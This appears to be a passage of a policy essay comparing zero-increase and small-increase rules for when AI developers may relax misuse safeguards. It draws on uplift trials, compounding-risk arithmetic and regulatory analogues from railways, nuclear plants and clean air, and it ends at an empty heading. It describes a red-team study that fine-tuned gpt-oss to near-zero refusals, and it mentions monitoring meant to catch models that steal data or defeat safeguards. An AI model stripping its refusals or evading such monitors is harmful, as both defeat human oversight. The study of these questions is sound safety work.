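Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a statistical model that combined the results of all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

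That interval allows anything from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of more than two and a half times, so a doubling can't be ruled out. Under the model, the probability that the effect is positive is about 85%. A reader who looks only for significant differences would conclude that the trial found nothing, while one who looks at the combined estimate would conclude that AI probably helps a little. The second conclusion uses more of the data, but the researchers chose the combined analysis only after low completion rates had weakened the planned one.

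*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such evaluations, recommends that developers state what their uplift experiments have enough power to detect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers report the size of an effect and its interval instead of relying on a yes-or-no test of significance. A company that cited this trial for "no significant uplift" without the 36% figure would be omitting the more informative part of the result.

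The trial also does not measure ΔR, the change in total risk from relaxing safeguards. It compared AI plus the internet with the internet alone. The control group had no access to a rival's model, and neither group used a model with its safeguards on. A precise estimate of zero would have meant that these models gave novices no help, so safeguards would hardly have been needed against novices. We also cannot tell from an estimate of 1.4 how much of the help a rival's model could have replaced. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate, since models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

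### A release decision that accepted a small increase

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to find out what an attacker might turn them into, because it could never recall them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, further with OpenAI's own methods.

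The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. They then made one version as capable as possible in biology by training it to search the web and answer specialist questions, including some about errors they had planted in laboratory protocols. They trained another version for cybersecurity on 264 hacking puzzles. They compared both versions with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" threshold in both areas.

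In biology, the retrained model scored below o3 on all of OpenAI's own tests except one, on which it scored one point higher. It was generally the strongest of the open models. It matched Kimi K2 on questions about practical laboratory knowledge, was slightly better than DeepSeek at finding errors in protocols, and had a statistically significant lead over all three other open models on a new troubleshooting test. On outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model with web access. In cybersecurity, retraining hardly improved scores, and every version stayed below o3.

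Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without substantially advancing what open models could do. They called the marginal risk small, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. A rule against any increase in the capabilities of open models would have blocked the release, because OpenAI's researchers had found a measurable lead on at least one test.

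OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) asks whether the release would "significantly advance the frontier" of biological capabilities in open models, but does not say how many points would count as significant, so it is unclear how large an increase would have been too much. The researchers acknowledge that some of their intervals are several points wide, so on some tests they could not tell whether two models were equal. They also did not retrain the rival models, which would probably have scored higher if they had. This omission exaggerates the lead of gpt-oss, so the estimate is cautious in this respect.

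Test scores are also only a rough guide to risk. A model that scores 4 points higher on a biology test might enable no additional attacks, or its lead might reflect the one skill most attackers lack. Wallace and colleagues note that they ignored other differences between models, such as how easy each is to retrain or run.

OpenAI was not using the relaxation clause in its Preparedness Framework here, because its Safety Advisory Group had concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High capability, so the framework did not require the safeguards for that level. OpenAI was also comparing releasing the model with not releasing it. It asked about rival open models after it had established that the model was below its own threshold. A company that relaxes safeguards on a model above the threshold cannot rely on that first finding, so its argument depends much more on the difference from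 rivals being small.

### Can an argument show zero without measurement?

Even if a company cannot show by measurement that its model adds zero risk, it might be able to show this by reasoning. It could argue that its model is worse than the rival's in every respect that matters to an attacker. If so, nobody would gain anything from the model, however weak its safeguards were, and no study would be necessary.

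The argument is valid if "every respect" is true, but that condition is very hard to meet. The retrained gpt-oss model, for example, was weaker than o3 on almost every test, but o3 could not fully replace it because attackers can use a downloaded model without OpenAI watching. Price, speed and familiarity can also matter to attackers as much as ability.

A model that scores lower on average in ability tests can still be better at some tasks. Suppose the rival's model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the company's answers 60. If all 60 are among the rival's 80, the company's model adds no correct answers. If the rival's model gets 10 of those 60 wrong, an attacker with both models can get 90 correct answers. To tell these cases apart, the company would have to compare the two models question by question, and even then the test would not cover everything an attacker might ask.

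Chen and colleagues offer a more formal version of this idea in their MARIA paper, on replacing an existing process with an AI system. They treat risk as separate dimensions, such as reliability, security and fairness, instead of one total. One system dominates another only if it is no worse on any chosen dimension and better on at least one. If the results conflict, the evaluators must call the systems incomparable and say what further tests or assumptions could settle the comparison.

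Under this rule, nobody has to decide how many privacy breaches are as bad as one security failure, and a company cannot hide a new danger behind an average. In the paper's case study, an AI system replaced one of two people who scored applications. The AI gave stable scores and saved time, but it agreed with the human reviewers less than they agreed with each other, and it could be vulnerable to instructions hidden in an application. Chen and colleagues stopped the case study before the dominance step, but with such mixed results, neither arrangement would dominate the other.

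A relaxation would often have the same result, perhaps serving defenders better but also raising the risk of misuse. Total risk could still fall, but the dominance test cannot show this. The test is therefore stricter than the zero-increase rule, which lets a gain in one area offset a loss in another.

The dominance test also requires measurement, since someone has to establish that a relaxation is "no worse" on each dimension. Suppose a relaxation truly changes nothing on ten dimensions, and the company estimates each from a sample. Each estimate has about an even chance of coming out slightly worse. If the errors are independent, the chance that none of the ten comes out worse is one in 1,024. The company would almost never pass the test unless it ignored small differences, which would require a margin for each dimension.

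A company can sometimes show that removing a safeguard adds no risk. If it discovers that it is running the same list of blocked phrases twice, it can delete one copy, and the model's behaviour cannot change. If it instead has two different filters and believes that one catches everything the other does, it has to test that belief. If a million test requests produced no disagreement, the company could conclude only that the filters probably disagree on fewer than about three in a million requests like those tested. The cases where it can be certain depend on its own system, which it can inspect completely, whereas an argument based on a rival's model always depends on how attackers behave.

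### The tolerance inside the zero-increase rule

A usable zero-increase rule therefore has to include a tolerance, even if it is unstated. Without one, a relaxation that doesn't change the risk would fail 95% of the time, and the rule would effectively ban nearly all relaxations. If a company wants such a ban, it would be simpler to adopt it openly.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a claim of zero added risk that relies on a tolerance. Its safety case is for an AI system that replaces one of two people who evaluate bids for government contracts. The claim is that the new process is "at least as safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one. Two human reviewers had disagreed in 3.0% of cases, and a human and the AI disagreed in 2.8%, which supports the claim.

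But Lee and colleagues also set an acceptance threshold of 5% for the difference. If this means percentage points, disagreement could have risen from 3% to nearly 8% and the process would still have met the threshold. The observed result was far better, so the threshold did no harm here. But a reader who saw only the words "at least as safe" would not know that the threshold allowed such a large increase.

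A company that uses Bayesian statistics, which assigns a probability to each possible effect, still needs a tolerance. It might promise to relax a safeguard only if it is 95% sure that the increase in risk is zero or less. If the true effect is exactly zero, and the company starts with no strong opinion about its direction, the probability it ends up with is as likely to be 10% as 90%, however much data it collects. It could reliably reach 95% only by assuming at the start that an effect of exactly zero is quite likely, which is what it was supposed to prove.

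Safety engineers in older industries accept that some risk remains after every precaution. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives the example of a nuclear plant, where there is always some chance of a radioactive spill and the people affected have to decide how much of that risk they will tolerate. They face the same decision about a possible increase in risk that a study could not rule out. Whoever sets the margin is deciding how much risk is acceptable, even if the company presents the margin as a technical detail of the test.

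The two rules still differ, partly because of who has to prove what. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a similar disagreement about dangerous models in general. Righetti looks for tests that would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous, whereas Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". If critics must prove that a relaxation increases risk, even a zero-increase rule permits almost anything, since a weak study will rarely find a significant increase. A small-increase rule that makes the company prove the increase is small can be much stricter in practice.

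If the Hong trial's interval of about −10 to +7 points had come from a test of relaxed safeguards, the company could go ahead under a zero-increase rule that puts the burden of proof on critics, because nobody would have shown an increase. It could not go ahead under a small-increase rule with a tolerance of 5 points and the burden on the company.

A rule must also specify what happens if the evidence is unclear. A company could compare either its best estimate or the upper limit of the interval with the tolerance. The trial's result, with a best estimate of −1.4 points, would pass both rules under the first method and neither under the second. The second method is safer and gives the company a reason to collect better data, but it may delay a harmless relaxation for years. For harms as rare as a biological attack, the company may never have enough data, in which case the rule's provision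 for unclear evidence determines whether the safeguard is relaxed.

In the next table, every rule puts the burden of proof on the company and uses the upper limit. The third column shows a usable version of the zero-increase rule, which requires the company to rule out an increase of 1 point and forbids a relaxation if the data show that some increase is real.

| Interval for the increase, in points | Zero increase, taken literally | Zero increase, with a 1-point margin | Small increase, with a 1-point tolerance |
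|---|---|---|---|
| −3.0 to −0.5 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| −0.6 to +0.7 | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| +0.2 to +0.7 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| −10 to +7 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The last two columns differ only in the third row, where the company knows that the relaxation adds a small amount of risk. The small-increase rule allows the company to accept that risk, while the zero-increase rule allows it to accept the possibility of a small increase but requires it to stop once it has confirmed one.

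That distinction can seem arbitrary, because the worst plausible increase is 0.7 points in both the second and third rows, and the company in the third row has only measured more precisely. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* notes that with more than 11,000 paired trials, even an effect far too small to matter will show up as a difference. A company under the zero-increase rule would therefore do best with a study just large enough to pass the margin but too small to detect the remaining increase.

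A defender of the zero-increase rule can reply that a company that has confirmed its decision will probably kill people is in a different moral position from one that has looked carefully and found nothing. This reply has some force if the company really did look carefully. Someone other than the company could set the study's size and the margin in advance, to keep the incentive from undermining the rule.

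## Which rule to adopt

The two rules lead to different decisions when a company has good evidence that relaxing a safeguard would add a little risk. People who favour the zero-increase rule worry mostly about the combined effect of many such decisions by several companies over the years. People who favour a tolerance point to what a company and its users lose when it keeps a safeguard that achieves little.

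### How small increases add up

Suppose total risk is 100 expected deaths a year and each relaxation may add 5% to the current level. After n relaxations, total risk is:

R = 100 × 1.05ⁿ

| Relaxations | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 105 |
| 5 | 128 |
| 10 | 163 |
| 15 | 208 |
| 30 | 432 |

Fifteen relaxations together more than double the risk, even though each passes the test on its own. Five companies would reach that number with three relaxations each. Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog that doesn't notice the water around it slowly heating. Each company can reasonably judge that its own contribution is small, so the rise may go unnoticed unless somebody monitors the total. In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Concordia AI and Z.AI give a similar warning about successive model releases and recommend that developers periodically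 check whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

Part of this growth occurs because each 5% applies to a level that earlier relaxations have already raised. If each relaxation could instead add a fixed 5 deaths a year, fifteen would bring the annual total to 175, and twenty would double the original level. The total would rise more slowly but still without limit.

A company can also split one large relaxation into several small ones. It could add 50% to the risk in nine steps of at most 5% each. David Krueger, an AI researcher who criticizes the whole idea of marginal risk, makes this point about AI development in general, where a developer can shrink the marginal risk of each step by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. Small increases also add up across developers. In his example, ten companies each increase the risk by 1% a month, so the total grows by about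 10% a month. At that rate it would more than triple in a year.

A supporter of the small-increase rule can reply that a cap on total risk would stop the build-up. Suppose a regulator forbids any relaxation that would take the total above 120. Three relaxations of 5% would raise it from 100 to about 116, and the regulator would refuse the fourth. This is a good reply, but it works only if somebody can measure the total and overrule a company. A company acting alone can cap only its own relaxations. If four companies each capped their own at 20%, they could still double the total together, since 1.2⁴ is 2.07.

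The zero-increase rule does not completely prevent accumulation either. It needs a margin in practice, because no study can prove that an increase is exactly zero. If each of fifteen approved relaxations actually increased risk by an undetected 1%, total risk would rise by about 16%. But that is far less than 108%, and the calculation assumes that all the errors are in the same direction.

### How one careless company can lower the standard

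When companies measure added risk against their competitors, one company that abandons safety norms could start what Williams and colleagues call a "race to the bottom", in which others lower their safeguards to stay competitive.

A company could start the race to weaker safeguards without being reckless. Meta considers benefits as well as risks when it decides how to release models below its critical threshold, which may make it more willing to release them with weak safeguards. Williams and colleagues point out that other companies could then lower their own safeguards because of Meta's models. They would be copying Meta's decision even if its reasons did not apply to them.

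To guard against this, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced its relaxation clause, includes the condition that the company's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. If two companies both followed this condition and knew each other's safeguards exactly, the race would stop just above the weaker company's level. The more careful company could relax its safeguards almost to that level, but the other would have no weaker rival to follow.

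Safeguards could fall lower if companies have imperfect knowledge of each other's. Suppose two companies start with equally strong safeguards, scored at 100, and each underestimates the other's by 10%. The first company thinks its rival is at 90 and relaxes to just above that. The second then thinks the first is at 81 and relaxes to just above that. After seven such moves, safeguards are at about 48, although each company sincerely believed it was the more protective one. The example assumes that a gap of 10% is enough to trigger the clause. If the clause required a larger gap, neither company in this example would relax its safeguards.

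The zero-increase rule would block most of these moves, because each probably adds some risk. But even this rule can let companies weaken their safeguards to match a rival's. Suppose a rival offers an unprotected model that every attacker already uses, and no attacker would gain anything from a second model. Five other companies could then remove their safeguards against misuse one after another, and none of the removals would add any risk (ΔR = 0).

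Total risk would not rise during this process, but it would become harder to reduce. If the rival later withdrew its model, attackers could move to any of the other five models. None of the five companies could lower the risk by restoring only its own safeguards, because attackers could still use the other four models. A company could count this lost protection in ΔR, which includes other people's later reactions, but the loss would be hard to estimate and the company could easily leave it out.

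### Who decides how much is small

A company that wants to relax a safeguard usually estimates the added risk itself and decides whether it is small. The incentives that can distort its view of a rival can distort this judgement too, and such a bias compounds over repeated relaxations. If fifteen relaxations each raised total risk by 10% but companies reported 5%, they would multiply total risk by 4.2 instead of the 2.1 implied by the reports.

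A rule that allows no added risk is harder to loosen over time than one that allows a small amount. A company can argue that a 5% increase is small, and next year that 7% isn't much more, but it can't argue that an increase it has measured is zero. Outsiders can also check whether a company has accepted a known increase more easily than they can check whether an increase is "meaningful". This practical advantage may matter more than the fact that small increases add up, because a tolerance limits risk only if somebody applies it honestly.

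Critics of the strict rule reply that nobody can prove a zero increase, so a company that takes the rule seriously will never relax anything, while a less scrupulous one will report that it found no increase and hope readers conclude that there was none. Anthropic's experience suggests that the problem is real. In February 2026, it wrote that its capability thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But those tests did not show that the risk was high, and larger laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished.

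Anthropic handled this doubt by applying the stronger safeguards anyway. So a standard can be useful even when no one can prove it has been met, if the company keeps its safeguards when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic also says that its old policy pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous chemical and biological content, which a looser policy might not have done.

However, the old policy did not last. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. Companies could likewise follow a zero-increase rule while it is easy and rewrite it once it becomes burdensome. A modest rule that a company keeps may prevent more harm than a strict one that it abandons, though under enough pressure it could abandon the modest rule too.

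### What safeguards cost

The best-documented estimate of a safeguard's overhead comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company's new monitoring takes an estimated 20%, roughly, of the computing power used to run the monitored models. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass possible problems to more powerful and expensive automated investigators. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff must pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

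The 20% overhead applies only to the computing that OpenAI monitors. Every 100 units of monitored work require about 20 more for monitoring, which is a sixth of the combined 120. If monitored work made up 30% of OpenAI's computing, monitoring would add 6% to the total. Constantin called the overhead "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it. OpenAI adds that the overhead varies substantially between workloads.

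A rival's unprotected model also gives a company little reason to drop this monitoring to save its cost. OpenAI introduced the monitoring mainly to catch its own models gaining unauthorized access, stealing data or defeating safeguards during training and testing. A rival's unprotected model mainly weakens the case for safeguards against misuse by customers, and companies have published less about what these cost. Anthropic says only that it introduced its stronger protections of May 2025, which include filters for chemical and biological weapons, at "reasonable costs".

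Other safety measures have become expensive. In August 2026, OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" from securing its research systems, and in November it acknowledged that its new requirements slow down the release of models. It would now be hard to say, as thezvi did in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* when the company published its 2025 framework, that there is no sign of OpenAI taking any precaution against its business interests.

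A company may recover some of these costs. Williams and colleagues suggest that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff, prepare a company for future regulation, and protect its good name after an accident. These benefits are hard to measure, but a company that ignores them overestimates what it would save by relaxing a safeguard.

Safeguards also harm users when they block legitimate work. Security teams may want to find flaws in their own systems, and hospitals may need to run a model on site because patient data cannot leave the building. Concordia AI and Z.AI list security work and local handling of sensitive data among the benefits of open-weight models. Relaxing access to a closed model can bring similar benefits.

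ΔR counts the attacks that security teams prevent but leaves out other benefits. For example, a thousand laboratories might finish useful research sooner without any change in total risk. The strict rule would forbid a relaxation that helped all of them if it added one expected death in a hundred years. This seems too strict, and is a good reason to allow some tolerance.

But the small-increase rule, as usually stated, does not account for benefits either. It would permit the same extra death if the only benefit were a slightly lower electricity bill for the company. To be consistent, supporters of the rule who use this argument should also require a benefit that is large enough to justify the added risk and is shared by people outside the company.

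This last condition matters because the company gets the savings while other people bear most of the risk. If a relaxation saves the company $50 million a year and adds half an expected death, anyone who dies may never have used an AI model or agreed to the risk. Lawsuits could make the company pay for some of the harm. Williams and colleagues think the case for liability may be particularly strong if a company recognizes a danger, protects against it, and later weakens the protection because of a competitor. Such a company would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

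### Whether a careful company can afford to fall behind

A company might also accept a small increase in risk to remain influential. Anthropic gives a version of this argument in its July 2026 policy, starting from the idea that society should care about the combined risk from all developers. If one developer paused to introduce safety measures while others continued without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit, and the world could end up less safe.

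Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic also argues that, in practice, one company may be unable to achieve some protections alone. It cites a report on protecting model weights in which the research organisation RAND found that its highest security level is not currently possible and will probably require help from national security agencies.

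This practical reason is convincing where it applies, since a company cannot keep a promise to do the impossible, but it does not support weakening a safeguard that already works. The argument about influence is less certain. GovAI notes that the claim that falling behind would be bad for safety is Anthropic's own. Anthropic made that claim about pausing development, which slows a company far more than a filter on biology questions does. To use the argument to justify relaxing a safeguard, the company would have to show that keeping the safeguard would make it fall behind, that it would then lose influence, and that this influence would have reduced risk by more than relaxing the safeguard increases it.

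Whether a relaxation raises or lowers total risk can depend on a guess. Suppose, using invented figures, that a relaxation directly adds 2 expected deaths a year, and that an influential safety-minded company could help bring about a law that would prevent 30. If the relaxation makes such a law 5 percentage points more likely, it prevents 1.5 expected deaths, and total risk still rises by 0.5. If it makes the law 10 points more likely, it prevents 3, and total risk falls by 1. It is hard to see what evidence a company could use to choose between the two estimates.

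In the second case, the relaxation would pass the zero-increase rule, because ΔR includes the indirect effects of the company's decision. If Anthropic's reasoning is correct, total risk would fall, so the reasoning is not a case for accepting a rise. The two rules treat this claim differently while nobody can prove it. The zero-increase rule would make the company keep its safeguard, at least if the company has the burden of proof. The small-increase rule would let the company relax it as long as the direct increase in risk is within the tolerance, so that little harm is done if the hoped-for influence never appears.

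The argument also becomes weaker when several companies use it. Suppose three companies each relax a safeguard to keep up with the other two, and each adds 2 expected deaths a year. None gains ground or influence over the others, but together they add 6 expected deaths a year. Each may believe that it is the responsible company whose success will make the world safer.

Common standards would solve much of this problem. Anthropic would like third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. OpenAI has proposed shared standards partly so that developers who put safety first do not suffer for it, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

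Until such standards exist, there is little evidence about how far a careful company falls behind its competitors. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 hurt its competitive position, but the company gave no figure. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, a decision that it said was unrelated to any safety incident. In early 2026, the best closed models led the best open ones by four months, and a six-week delay would reduce such a lead by about a third. A closed competitor, however, could be much closer behind.

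### Putting effort where it lowers risk most

Safety staff and computing power are limited, so a company that uses them on a nearly useless safeguard has less for a better one. Concordia AI and Z.AI apply this idea to testing in their November 2026 framework. They recommend the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones. Models about level with the best closed ones would get standardized evaluations and shared safety guidance, while models well below that level would need only simplified evaluation and self-governance by the industry and its users.

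Closer scrutiny of frontier models makes sense because a model ahead of all others can give attackers something new. But a model's distance from the frontier is an imperfect guide to its danger. As other models improve, an existing model falls further behind without becoming less capable, so one that could help someone make a biological weapon last year still can. Lighter scrutiny is justified if defences have improved in the meantime, or if attackers already have equally useful alternatives. Z.AI develops open-weight models, so it has an interest in lighter rules for models behind the frontier.

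In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Concordia AI and Z.AI use comparison with other models to decide how much scrutiny a release needs, but they also set a separate limit on the risk. They draw red lines for outcomes they consider unacceptable, and a developer must suspend the release of any model that crosses one. They judge how much risk is acceptable partly by society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

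It may seem that only the small-increase rule lets a company move its effort to where it does the most good. Suppose a filter costs $50 million a year and prevents 0.1 expected deaths, while the same money spent on protecting the model's weights would prevent 5. Removing the filter adds 0.1, which the zero-increase rule forbids. If the company makes both changes together, however, the result is:

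ΔR = 0.1 − 5 = −4.9

The strict rule therefore allows the exchange, as long as the company spends the money on better protection. If it spends the savings on advertising, ΔR is 0.1 and the relaxation fails. The small-increase rule might permit the relaxation in either case, because it doesn't depend on how the savings are used. The argument from limited resources is good, but it supports combining several changes into one decision more than it supports allowing a small increase in risk.

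### Does a rival's recklessness excuse anything?

Both rules take the rival's behaviour as given, which Krueger thinks is the wrong place to start. He imagines a laboratory that modifies dangerous viruses, with security so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The laboratory then learns of a second one that is just as careless. He thinks this obviously does not make the first laboratory's conduct acceptable.

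Krueger allows that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but doubts that most people would accept it from someone who puts everybody's lives at risk. He also argues that developers should agree not to build systems that pose unacceptable risks, and that comparing themselves with reckless competitors makes such cooperation harder. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor has had more deaths. But they add that people occasionally reason this way in research on dangerous pathogens. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add relatively little risk. Unlike AI development, however, such research is under strict regulatory oversight.

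Krueger's example is a good answer to a company whose only excuse is that others behave badly, but it does not refute either rule. A laboratory with a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month has about an 11% chance over a year. If two such laboratories operate independently, the chance that at least one starts a pandemic is about 21%. The second laboratory adds about 10 percentage points, which would fail the zero-increase rule and any sensible version of the small-increase rule. The difficult cases arise when another careless company adds very little risk.

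A commenter on Krueger's argument supplied such a case. Krueger had estimated that with three to ten leading AI developers, the marginal risk from one of them would be only three to ten times smaller than the total. The commenter imagined three developers, each with an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. Each has a 10% chance of making its system safe enough not to, and the outcome depends on whichever developer gets there first. With k developers, the chance of catastrophe is:

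0.9 × (1 − 0.2ᵏ)

| Developers | Chance that somebody builds the system | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 |

The third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points to a total risk of 89.28%, or about one part in 31. Krueger accepted that his estimate had been too simple. A small-increase rule with a tolerance of 3 percentage points would allow this developer to take part in a project that will very likely kill everyone.

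The figure of 2.88 depends on counting this developer last. All three are identical, so each can say that the other two would go ahead anyway and that it adds only 2.88 points. Together they would admit to 8.64 points and leave the other 80.64 to nobody. If we count the same developer first, its share is 72 points. One way to avoid choosing an order is to average over all of them, a method that game theorists call the Shapley value. Each developer then gets:

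(72 + 14.4 + 2.88) / 3 = 29.76 points

These shares do add up to the total. They also show that, strangely, each developer looks less culpable by marginal risk as the number of reckless developers grows. With five such developers, the chance of catastrophe is nearly 90%, but the last one adds only about 0.12 points.

The figure of 2.88 is still correct for the case where one developer withdraws and the others carry on, but it does not cover an agreement by all three to stop, which would remove the entire 89.28%. The commenter also acknowledged that calculations of marginal risk ignore the possibility of coordination.

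The same problem can arise when companies relax safeguards against misuse. Suppose one unprotected model leads to one extra successful attack a year, and two together lead to 1.2. Whichever company relaxes its safeguards first adds 1, and the other adds 0.2. If they act on the same day, each can claim to be second. If the rule allows 0.3 extra attacks a year, both would pass by assuming that the other will go ahead, and together they would add 1.2.

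Courts have faced similar problems. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who is exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can say that the worker would have become ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable for failing to protect its workers. Williams and colleagues think AI companies could face similar liability if several models contribute to the same harm, though they did not attempt a full legal analysis.

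The order matters less for safeguards against losing control of a model. Suppose that one of the commenter's three developers relaxes its safety measures, so that its chance of making the system safe falls from 10% to 5%. It has about a 33% chance of getting there first, so the chance of catastrophe rises by:

(0.992 / 3) × 5 = 1.65 points

The increase is the same whether or not the other two developers have relaxed their measures, so no developer can make its share look smaller by claiming to be last. If all three relax their measures, the total rises by three times as much.

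If a company accepts Krueger's objection, neither rule is enough on its own. The company would also need a limit on the risk from its own model that does not depend on its rivals. The blogger thezvi expresses a similar view about OpenAI's framework, writing that other companies share many of its faults but "Reality does not grade on a curve."

A defender of the two rules can reply that a company saves nobody by refusing to relax a safeguard that attackers can already avoid. This is true if the company's decision has no effect on its rivals. But a refusal may help keep it possible for developers to agree to stop. Krueger points out that if a single project is dangerous enough, even its own developer has reason not to want it. Developers are then in a stag hunt, a game in which each is willing to hold back as long as it trusts the others to do so. They could agree to stop with little enforcement,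 whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each would gain by breaking the agreement, so somebody would have to enforce it.

### When each rule is the better choice

The zero-increase rule is better for someone who expects many relaxations and doubts that anyone will limit the total added risk. It also suits someone who thinks companies will assess their own relaxations and understate the risk, or that rivals will treat each relaxation as permission for another. It makes most sense for very large or irreversible harms, such as a pandemic, because a company cannot correct a mistake it discovers afterwards.

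The small-increase rule is better for someone who believes an outside body will decide in advance how much added risk to allow and cap the total, and that the benefits of relaxing safeguards will reach people other than the company's shareholders. The harm should also be limited and repairable, as with many ordinary cyberattacks. Someone might also prefer this rule because they expect companies to evade or abandon a strict one, and think an honest estimate of a small increase is better than a false claim of none.

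The beliefs behind the zero-increase rule currently seem closer to the facts. No company has published a figure for ε, and no outside body limits the combined effect of different companies' relaxations. A usable version of the strict rule, with a margin set by someone other than the company, is therefore the safer choice for biological weapons and loss of control. A small tolerance is easier to justify in cybersecurity, where wider access can also help defenders, but many of the relaxations that help defenders most would pass the strict rule anyway.

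Someone who is still unsure can consider which mistakes a company can undo. A company that keeps a useless safeguard can remove it next month, but one that removes a useful safeguard cannot take back the help that attackers receive before it is restored.

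## Limiting and reviewing a relaxation

Whichever rule a company adopts, outsiders can hold it to that rule only if it has written down the baseline, the tolerance and the standard of evidence in advance. Railway, nuclear and air-quality regulators have worked this way for decades. The railway rule is close to a zero-increase rule, while the nuclear and air-quality rules allow small increases within limits.

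### Railways: at least as safe as before

GAMAB stands for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, French for "globally at least as good". Williams and colleagues describe it as a prominent concept in European transport regulation. French law applies nearly the same test to metros and trams. A new or substantially altered system must be at least as safe overall as existing systems providing a comparable service.

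Because GAMAB compares risk "globally", engineers can increase one risk if they reduce another by at least as much. Driverless trains that add 0.1 expected deaths a year through door accidents but prevent 0.3 by avoiding collisions would pass. The zero-increase rule allows the same kind of trade. But GAMAB compares one system with another and does not limit total risk. A new line that is as safe per journey as the old ones passes, even though it carries more people and will have accidents of its own.

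EU Regulation 402/2013, which covers significant changes to railways, also requires that any reference system a railway company uses for comparison has proved acceptably safe in use and still qualifies for approval today. A rival's unprotected AI model would fail this test, because nobody has shown that it is acceptably safe. An independent body checks the railway company's assessment.

### Nuclear power: small increases that depend on the total

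The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allows nuclear plants to add a little risk. An operator that wants to change the terms of a plant's licence, for instance to test a pump less often, can follow the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174. Revision 3, which the NRC announced in *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), still seems to be the current version.

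The plant estimates how much the change would raise the frequency of core damage, an accident in which the reactor's fuel overheats and breaks down. The limits are per reactor per year:

| Increase in core damage frequency | Condition on the plant's total | NRC's response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | None, unless the total may be well above 1 in 10,000 | Will consider the change |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Total must be below 1 in 10,000 | Will consider the change |
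| Above 1 in 100,000 | Any total | Will not normally consider the change |

Every figure in the table is ten times lower for large early releases of radioactivity, which could reach people before they can evacuate.

The guide also expects plants to track the cumulative effect of their changes. A plant that starts at a risk of 20 in a million and adds 9 in a million with each change would reach 92 in a million after eight changes. The ninth would take it to 101 in a million, above the limit of 100 in a million (1 in 10,000).

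Besides meeting the numerical limits, the plant must keep several independent layers of protection and sufficient safety margins, and monitor the effects of the change.

### Clean air: a fixed amount above a dated baseline

The US Clean Air Act has a programme called Prevention of Significant Deterioration for areas where the air is cleaner than national standards require. Without it, factories could pollute that air until it only just met the standards. The programme sets a baseline concentration for each pollutant, usually the level when the first large polluter in the area applied for a permit, and allows a fixed increase above it.

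For nitrogen dioxide, the increment in most areas is 25 micrograms per cubic metre, as an annual average. In large national parks and wilderness areas it is only 2.5. The total concentration also cannot exceed the national standard of about 100. In most areas, a baseline of 40 can therefore rise to 65, but a baseline of 90 can rise only to 100.

All the polluters in an area share one increment. If the first factory uses 15 of the 25 micrograms, 10 remain for the rest, and a later applicant may have to get an existing factory to cut its emissions. Sharing the increment prevents the build-up that occurs when each company measures only its own small addition. A large new factory must also install the best available pollution controls, even if most of the increment is unused. Under a similar rule, an AI company could not use up its tolerance just to save money on a safeguard it could easily afford.

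### What AI lacks

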